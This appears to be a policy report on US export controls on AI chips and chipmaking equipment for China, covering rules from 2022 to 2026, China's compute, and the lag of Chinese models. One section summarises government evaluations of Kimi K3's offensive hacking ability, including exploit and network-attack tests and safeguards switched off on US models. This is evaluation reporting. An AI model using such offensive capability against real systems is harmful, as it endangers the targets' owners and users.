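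The United States cannot inspect Taiwanese factories at will, so the rule depends heavily on companies' willingness to obey it. They usually comply because they need American machines, software and customers. A Chinese factory that already expects to lose all three has much less reason to do so.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The United States introduced its first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. They covered only chips that both had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia therefore produced the H800, which had the H100's processing performance but slower connections. It sold this chip legally in China.

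The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised these rules a year later. BIS dropped the test for connection speed, which brought the H800 under control, and added a test for performance density. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China, and to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Nvidia responded with the H20, which it designed to fit the new limits. Any fixed threshold encourages this kind of response, since designers can see exactly what they may sell.

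In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS tried to control AI chips across the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have created three tiers of countries:

- Eighteen close partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, could buy chips with few limits.
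- Most other countries could import only limited amounts unless they or their companies obtained special approval. The basic national cap was about 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.
- China and other arms-embargoed countries remained almost entirely cut off.

The rule would also have controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed AI models. The middle tier was awkward for an alliance because it included Poland, Portugal and Greece, all members of both NATO and the European Union, as well as Israel, Switzerland and India.

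The Trump administration never enforced the AI diffusion rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The replacement took eighteen months. Until then, the rule remained formally in place but had no effect, while the older controls on China still applied.

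### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The chip was below the thresholds, but officials were concerned about its fast memory and connections. BIS can impose such a requirement by notifying a company directly, without first rewriting the general rule. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments as a result.

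The administration reversed the decision in July and agreed to grant licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, so sales stayed small.

President Trump went much further in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same TPP, which is almost seven times the H20's. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, put the decision into law. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X just qualifies with a TPP of 20,919, but Nvidia's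 B200 is well over the limit at about 36,000.

Applicants have to meet several conditions:

- American customers must be able to get enough of the chip, and production for China must not take factory capacity away from them.
- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau must not exceed 50 per cent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.
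- An independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment.
- The sale must not break the separate rules on military users and uses.

The government also takes 25 per cent through a tariff on the chips when they enter the United States for testing. The 50 per cent cap is a share of American purchases rather than of total production, so if Americans receive a million H200s, Chinese companies may receive 500,000. But the cap applies to each product separately, so it will stop growing as American customers move to newer chips.

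### Approvals and shipments

BIS rarely publishes licensing data, so until recently outsiders could only guess how many chips it had approved under this policy. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to release the figures (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 H200 and MI325X chips to Chinese companies, about 26 per cent of the 3.4 million that applicants had requested.

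Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, which together make up 31 per cent of the total. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, doubted that the Commerce Department had carried out a serious national security review. The department defends its approvals by pointing to the security requirements in the January rule.

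An approved sale may still not happen, because the buyer may change its mind, the Chinese government may object, or the seller may be unable to meet the conditions. In May 2026 Reuters found that about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200 but had received none. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chip to China, according to its statement in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*.

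There is no public figure for the number of chips delivered, but the evidence suggests it was far below 879,000, so the approvals are better evidence of American policy than of China's computing power. In six months, the administration approved sales to Chinese companies of more than 17 times as many chips as the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed Poland in three years.

### The November 2026 rule

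Chinese companies could use chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries, which is known as remote access. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that China gets about 24 per cent of its AI computing power this way, as Mint reported. BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It took this position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

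The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely ended this exemption for AI chips. Press reports date the rule differently because BIS announced it on 15 November 2026 and filed it for public inspection the next day, before publishing it on 19 November. It took effect on publication, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The interim final rule is already binding, but BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it.

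The rule applies to data centres in any country outside the United States if their customers have headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes new limits on data centres located in the embargoed countries.

**Leasing computing power.** A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with a total of more than 12 million TPP. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work among several sites. According to National Law Review, 758 H100s or H200s would exceed the threshold, as would five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks. This is little computing power for a leading AI developer. Running at 40 per cent of their theoretical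 speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s would take nearly 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the training compute at which Anthropic's proposed regulation would begin.

The rule also covers indirect access, such as when a data centre rents its chips to a Singaporean company that trains models for a Chinese one. Suppliers must ask data centres how they check their customers' ownership. If a data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. BIS reviews applications case by case.

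Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Johnson applies the 90-day period to companies with pending or current chip sales, but they have a separate allowance of 30 days for some shipments already on their way. One company that probably needs a licence is Aolani, a Singaporean cloud provider that rents Nvidia chips to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to Mint.

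A data centre does not need a licence for computing power that a Chinese customer uses only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products or videos. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the exemption excludes any system designed or used to generate new content. Compliance will be hard to check because Alibaba and ByteDance run large recommender systems and also develop advanced AI models, and the same chips can do both.

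The rule as written also does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could in principle rent the same chips in Texas that it now struggles to rent in Malaysia, although American providers might refuse to rent to it.

Chips now need a licence for five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), whatever the buyer intends to do with them. BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries unusually high, and it can add others. Buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, so an American cloud company can expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved organisations.

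The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to design their own AI chips and have them made in foreign factories. Factories and packaging companies need a licence to ship certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". Companies headquartered outside a list of favoured countries cannot qualify as authorized. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers without existing approval.

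BIS formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its tiers of countries and its control on AI models. It kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. Without that rule, the new controls would miss many of the chips in foreign data centres.

### Legal doubts and pressure on partners

BIS may have claimed more power than Congress gave it. The agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit authority over cloud computing, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale sees this as a reason to doubt that BIS can impose every part of the rule. A court could decide that BIS has the authority to control the transfer of a chip but not the service of renting it out.

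BIS also now argues that its 2023 rule, which required a licence for chips exported "for" a Chinese company, always covered data centres where a single Chinese company rented more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Many had relied on the agency's earlier statements that renting out computing power was not an export, so they have a reasonable complaint, whatever the courts decide about future leases.

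Under the rule, the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip controls or a lower status in the export control system. Companies from Singapore and Israel, which both belong to Pax Silica, are among those facing new licence requirements.

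## Have the controls slowed China's AI development?

China has far less computing power than the United States, but its best AI models trail the American ones by only about half a year. Supporters of export controls tend to cite the first fact and opponents the second. The number of people and businesses China can serve with its models is a third measure, which gets less attention. Controls could hold back any one of the three without much affecting the others.

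### How much compute China has

Analysts usually count China's AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could perform as many 8-bit operations per second. Nobody has an exact figure, but two analysts for ChinaTalk, who did not compare numbers until they had finished, both arrived at roughly 2.8 million. For *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, one added up chip shipments, reports of smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity, while the other worked backwards from the workloads of Chinese AI services. The first was confident only that the figure was right to within an order of magnitude. The second wrote in ChinaTalk's companion article that both might be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

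Later estimates are higher. The Institute for Progress put the total at 4.6 million in October and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The institute also estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI. A November model in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented chips at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly a fifth of China's supply, which implies a total of about 6 million. China's supply grew during 2026, but the estimates also use different assumptions, so the differences between them don't measure that growth.

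Chinese figures are hard to compare with any of these. China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power (an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second) at the end of September 2026, up 146 per cent in a year, according to conference figures in 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). That equals about 2.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or 1.3 million if it refers to 8-bit. The growth rate implies about 1,050 exaflops in September 2025, but the Chinese government counted 1,590 just three months later, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The two counts are probably based on different definitions of AI computing power.

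### Bought, smuggled and rented chips

Legal purchases have given China less compute than the amount spent would suggest. China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips between their introduction in 2024 and the American restriction of April 2025. Because the H20 is slow, these imports came to only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI. The unit undervalues the H20, whose fast memory makes it good at running models. Chinese companies have received far fewer of the more powerful H200 chips than American officials have approved.

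Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch used two methods. On the export side, it compiled indictments and press investigations, which alleged the smuggling of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that comes from a single case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch then allowed for false allegations and failed deliveries, and scaled the result up for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the volume each one handles, which gave a median of about 700,000.

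Most of the uncertainty comes from undiscovered smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that outsiders have found about 25 per cent of the diverted chips but allows for a range of 10 to 80 per cent, guided partly by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Customs data also suggest a large trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Individual shipments are much harder to trace. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit, identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth $13.4 million in total.

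According to Mint, the Institute for Progress attributes about 22 per cent of China's AI compute in 2026 to smuggling, on top of the 24 per cent it attributes to remote access. If these figures are right, nearly half of China's compute comes from chips that either evaded the controls or, until November 2026, largely fell outside them. The institute wants tighter controls, but other estimates of remote access are fairly close to its own. ChinaTalk put the share at more than a third in April and about a fifth in November. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add over 60 per cent to China's own compute.

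Rented chips are more useful than their share suggests because they sit in large clusters, which developers need to train advanced models. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of the compute China can use for frontier work. Three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

### Chips made in China

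Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that this figure will halve in 2027 even if Huawei doubles its output to four million chips, because Nvidia is growing much faster.

The Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei's output is only 1 to 2 per cent of the whole American industry's, according to a Hudson Institute analysis by Feith. It expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. If a B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, as the similar B200 is, that is 140,000 to 370,000 H100-equivalents. China rents several times that much computing power abroad.

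Huawei struggles with both the quality and quantity of its chips. Its most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's chips, remains at the 7 nm generation because the United States and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory the tightest limit. Chinese memory makers such as CXMT cannot yet supply enough of it, and without foreign memory Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028.

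Huawei is still making progress. ServerNews reports that the company expects to sell the Ascend 960DT, a chip for training models, in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, and has installed more than 1,000 of its large Atlas 900 computing systems. Even so, Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek all rely mainly on Nvidia chips, according to Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

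### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to measure how long China takes to match a score that an American model has already reached. By Epoch AI's estimate, the lag has averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14 months. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 (with an error range of 148.8 to 157.2) and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 (141.0 to 147.2).

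The Institute for Progress estimates the lag at 6.5 months, but it used the same index, so its figure is not independent confirmation. Most leading Chinese laboratories release their best models with open weights, which means anyone with enough hardware can run them. The lag between American and Chinese models is therefore closely related to the lag between closed and open-weight models.

Other measures make the gap look smaller. On Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the top American model scored 1,503 there in March 2026 and the top Chinese model 1,464. Its figure of 2.7 per cent for the gap means little because the scale's starting point is arbitrary. On a standard chess-style rating scale, a 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Ordinary questions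 may not reveal much difference between two very capable models.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on narrow hacking skills and on long attacks against simulated networks. It found that the gap between open-weight and closed models had shrunk in 2026 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*).

### The Kimi K3 assessment

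On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it described as comparable to the best American models. A week later UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an evaluation of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The evaluation used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earns credit for each level of progress. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

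| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench flaws with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | No figure | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* gives the American average on ExploitBench, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that GLM-5.2 failed to achieve arbitrary code execution. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* infers from the assessment that K3 is about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

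The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network also had no one defending it.

The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The public gets versions with the safeguards on, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For someone with bad intentions, the practical difference between K3 and a stronger American model may be smaller than the difference in their scores.

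### From missing compute to months of delay

A simple formula shows how long a lag one might expect from a shortage of compute. Effective compute is the physical amount of computing multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose that it grows g-fold each year in the leading country, and that a rival always has R times less. The rival matches the leader's present level once growth has made up the factor R. If this takes L years, then g^L = R, which gives:

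L = ln R ÷ ln g

The table gives the result in months. A g of 5 could represent growth in hardware alone, and a g of 15 could represent the same growth combined with algorithms that become three times as efficient each year.

| Shortfall (R) | Lag if g = 5 | Lag if g = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 10 months | 6 months |
| 5-fold | 12 months | 7 months |
| 10-fold | 17 months | 10 months |
| 16-fold | 21 months | 12 months |

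Faster growth shortens the lag because the rival needs less time to make up the same ratio, but each month of lag matters more when models are improving faster.

According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress calculated that a 16-fold compute shortfall should produce a lag of about 13 months, which corresponds to a g of about 13. It observed a lag half as long. In this formula, halving the lag is equivalent to replacing R with its square root, so Chinese models perform as if their developers had a quarter of the American compute instead of a sixteenth.

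The institute credits distillation with closing roughly half the gap. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported distillation by Chinese companies. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million interactions, through over 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. These claims come from competitors, and China has rejected American accusations of malicious distillation. If the claims are accurate, distillation lets Chinese companies use their own chips less, because American data centres generate the training material. CNAS (2026) adds that once one Chinese company has distilled a model, others can freely distil from the result.

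But the formula cannot isolate the effect of distillation, because anything else that helps a follower would shorten the lag in the same way. Chinese laboratories have made real efficiency gains, and followers run fewer failed experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas spread when researchers talk or change jobs, and how laboratories can reconstruct a method from public information. Knowing that something is possible may be enough to persuade a laboratory to put resources into copying it.

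Leaked chips have clearly helped Chinese laboratories, but they are a less convincing explanation for the missing six months. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories, which could only have rented or smuggled them, according to ChinaTalk. The White House has also accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned chips in Thailand, which China's embassy denies. However, the Institute for Progress already includes smuggled and rented chips in its estimate of China's compute. These chips help explain why the shortfall is 16-fold instead of larger, but they can explain the short lag only if the institute has undercounted them.

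Comparing national totals may also be misleading, since no laboratory uses a whole country's chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10 per cent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent, a five- to tenfold difference. With a g of 15, a fivefold shortfall would produce a seven-month lag even without distillation, which is about the lag Epoch AI observes. China could also catch up by concentrating its chips in one project.

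### How widely China can deploy its models

A chip shortage may hurt deployment more than training. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, raised this possibility in January 2025 in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. He noted that models that reason at length before answering occupy chips for longer, leaving fewer for other users.

Events since then fit his suggestion. DeepSeek lacked the compute to serve its V4 model to large numbers of customers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers for the same reason, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*. Kimi K3 is free to download but far too large for a personal computer. It needs advanced chips, and American companies design nearly all of them.

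Some of the shortage comes from the way China distributes its chips. Expensive processors sat idle in many new Chinese data centres in 2025, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) criticised the government for allocating chips to companies inefficiently. China's total number of chips therefore overstates how many its best laboratories can use.

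China nevertheless had 602 million generative AI users at the end of 2025, according to the government, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies is about 10 per cent of that of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. This partly reflects free models and low prices, so revenue is a poor measure of how much people use Chinese models.

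Factories and ordinary businesses often don't need the largest models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that efficient open models let Chinese manufacturers adopt AI with less computing power, and that using AI gives them industrial data to improve it. Controls on the most advanced chips would do little to stop this. Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world than about reaching human-level AI first. If so, the controls are most effective at slowing progress toward a goal that Beijing considers less important.

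### Have the controls preserved the American lead?

The Council on Foreign Relations says the restrictions on compute helped create America's seven-month lead and expects that closing the loopholes would extend it to years. The evidence on hardware supports part of this. Four years after the first broad controls, China's main developers still prefer Nvidia chips, and Huawei cannot make nearly enough substitutes. Using Huawei's chips also delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

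Chinese models provide less evidence that the controls are working. If the controls were gradually depriving Chinese laboratories of compute, the models' lag should be growing, but the latest estimates are close to the average since 2023. Heim gave a reason to expect a delayed effect. A flaw in the 2022 rules let Nvidia keep selling powerful chips to China for a year, DeepSeek reportedly already had 20,000 A100s (an older Nvidia chip), and the leading systems of early 2025 needed only about that many. The effect should become stronger as training runs grow. OpenAI used about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, and a single model could need millions by 2030, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. This is a reasonable prediction, but nearly two years after Heim made his argument, estimates of the lag do not yet support it.

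China would probably have less compute than the United States even without controls, because its companies have less money to spend. Chan says they are constrained by capital as well as compute. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs projected that the largest American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, roughly 7.5 times the $102 billion projected for China's major technology companies. Spending alone might therefore account for much of the 16-fold difference in training compute. But Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips, in which case the controls would be partly responsible for the low spending.

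### Have they made China more self-sufficient?

Phenomenal World argues that the controls are at least as likely to have stimulated Chinese innovation as to have contained it. It presents DeepSeek's success in January 2025 as a dilemma for supporters of the controls: either DeepSeek managed without American hardware, which would show that the hardware is unnecessary, or it obtained banned chips, which would show that the controls don't work. Heim's account suggests that DeepSeek could instead have bought many of its chips legally, before the United States closed the gaps in the rules.

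The controls have almost certainly encouraged Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, since they cannot count on other suppliers. But Beijing already wanted self-sufficiency, which was official policy in 2015, seven years before the first broad controls on AI chips. Self-sufficiency also has a drawback, because limited compute forces Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and building resilience to later sanctions, according to RAND.

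So far there is much more evidence that China is trying to build its own chip industry than that it is succeeding. Huawei is designing better chips and making more of them, but its output is still shrinking relative to Nvidia's. The argument that the controls backfire by pushing China to make its own chips could look much stronger in ten years if Chinese companies learn to make their own high-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking machines. Restrictions on chips give China a reason to build that industry, but restrictions on the machines make it harder, so the result depends heavily on whether allies keep restricting the machines.

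### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, defended the decision to resume H20 sales in July 2025 by saying that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Developers who write their software for Nvidia chips find it hard to switch, and Nvidia's sales take business from Huawei. The United States would also be able to threaten to cut off the supply.

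Lutnick's remark angered Chinese officials, who told companies not to buy the H20, and China's internet regulator later banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether, according to Phenomenal World. The government made official exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Chinese companies still want the chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, but American officials returned the applications without a decision, according to ChinaTalk.

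This evidence shows that Chinese companies depend on Nvidia, but not that selling them more chips would keep them dependent. China imported many H20s until April 2025 while still supporting Huawei. The sudden American restriction that month also gave Chinese buyers a good reason to distrust Nvidia as a supplier. A better test would need several years of reliable sales, which neither government has allowed. Every chip sold during such a test would add to the compute that the controls are meant to limit.

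### The missing comparison

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe how China's AI development would have gone if its companies could have bought Nvidia's best chips freely after 2022. Comparing the years before and after the controls does not help much, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first ones took effect, and the investment boom that followed changed the whole AI industry. Other countries are an imperfect comparison too. Many American allies have had much freer access to chips than China has, yet only the United States and China host developers of the most capable models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Access to chips is clearly not enough by itself, but that doesn't show what Chinese companies would have done with freer access.

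No one can say how many months of America's lead come from the controls, or how much weaker Huawei would be if Chinese companies had been free to buy Nvidia's chips. The controls may have slowed China even if its models lag only slightly, since the lag might have been smaller still without them. China might also have been well behind in compute without the controls, so a large gap there doesn't prove that they worked.

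The remote-access rule of November 2026 may provide a better test, because it affects a large share of China's compute all at once, and the size of that share is fairly well known. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops would put China's frontier compute a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. The rule's effect depends heavily on enforcement. The largest operator in Johor earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that is probably ByteDance, and the rule's exemption for recommender systems might cover some of that business. Industry officials expect that some smaller operators may find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint.

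The effect of even full enforcement might be hard to detect in China's models. If China lost all its rented clusters, which provide a third of its frontier compute, its shortfall would grow by half. The formula would then add about two months to the lag with a g of 15, or three months with a g of 5. Either increase is much smaller than the ten months by which the lag has varied since 2023.

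## Why do allies disagree about restricting chipmaking machines?

Controls on chipmaking machines require several governments to cooperate because companies in different countries sell similar equipment. If the United States stops Lam Research from selling an etching machine to a Chinese factory but Japan lets Tokyo Electron sell a comparable one, Lam loses the revenue while the factory still gets a machine that meets most of its needs. The United States has no lithography machines of its own to withhold, so it depends on the Netherlands and Japan to restrict theirs. The three governments have restricted the most advanced chipmaking machines since 2023, but they disagree about older machines, repairs and who should decide.

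### A two-country example

Suppose countries A and B make interchangeable machines that a rival wants to buy. The payoffs here are invented. If both sell, each earns 4. If only one sells, it takes most of the other's customers and earns 7. If both withhold, neither earns anything, but both become more secure, which A values at 10 and B at 3.

| | B sells | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A sells** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 7, B gets 0 |
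| **A withholds** | A gets 0, B gets 7 | A gets 10, B gets 3 |

Country B does better by selling chipmaking machines, whatever country A does. A would rather withhold them, but only if B does too, so both countries sell. This gives them a combined payoff of 8, when it could have been 13.

A could pay B to withhold. B gives up 4 by joining A (7 minus 3), so it would accept any payment above 4, and A could pay almost 6 and still do better than when both sell. With a payment of 5, A ends up with 5 and B with 8.

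A could also threaten B with a penalty of 5 for selling. This would reduce B's payoff from selling alone to 2, so B would withhold and get 3. The rival gets no machines, just as with compensation, but B is worse off than when both countries sold, so it has a reason to resent the arrangement and look for ways around it. The threat also works only if B believes it, and B may not, because punishing an ally usually hurts the country that does it.

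If B came to fear the rival nearly as much as A does, and valued the extra security at 8, it would withhold the machines without being paid or threatened, but only if it trusted A to withhold them too. So allies that agree about a danger still need a way to coordinate.

The example leaves out the rival's own manufacturers. Chinese toolmakers are already at or near the level advanced chips require in etching and deposition, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, although they could not quickly replace all the Japanese machines in use. China has no equivalent lithography machine in volume production, so joint restrictions should achieve more in lithography than in etching.

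### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States and its allies faced the same problem in the Cold War. In 1949 they set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which kept lists of goods that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc and, later, China. A member that wanted an exception needed the others' consent. Most members saw the Soviet Union as a serious danger, and the United States also threatened, under a 1951 law, to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the bloc.

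Some companies broke the rules anyway. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers, and a Norwegian company supplied the controllers. Congress later barred Toshiba Machine from the American market for three years.

CoCom disbanded in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement took its place two years later. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself what to license, and none can veto another's sale. According to CSIS, the arrangement is a poor tool for restricting China's chip industry because adding an item to the lists requires every member's consent, including Russia's, and can take up to three years. The founding document also rules out controls aimed at a particular state. Some members have therefore begun to coordinate controls outside the official lists, an approach known as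 "Wassenaar minus one".

### The controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States acted first and hoped its allies would follow. Besides restricting AI chips, BIS required licences for American equipment going to Chinese factories that made advanced chips, then defined as processors at 16 nm or below, DRAM at 18 nm or below, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. It also required American citizens and companies to get a licence before supporting such production in any way, even with wholly foreign machines. American toolmakers therefore had to stop selling machines to these factories and servicing the ones already installed.

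The Netherlands and Japan announced their own controls in March 2023, reportedly as part of a deal with Washington. Japan's took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese factories used the delay to stock up. China imported $5 billion worth of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a *Financial Times* analysis that CSIS cites. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

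The allied controls were also narrower. Kevin Wolf, a former US export control official, told the Senate that they would not restrict Dutch or Japanese citizens who supported advanced production in China, target particular Chinese companies, or stop supplies to Chinese toolmakers. Japan also did not adopt a presumption of denial, so its officials had more freedom to approve sales.

Much of the current dispute concerns immersion lithography, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and a film of water between the lens and the wafer. It is older than EUV, but a factory can expose the same layer several times to print finer patterns than a single exposure allows. China's SMIC uses immersion machines from ASML and Nikon in its 7 nm production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The Netherlands restricted the more advanced models in 2023 and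 brought two older ones under its licensing system in September 2024.

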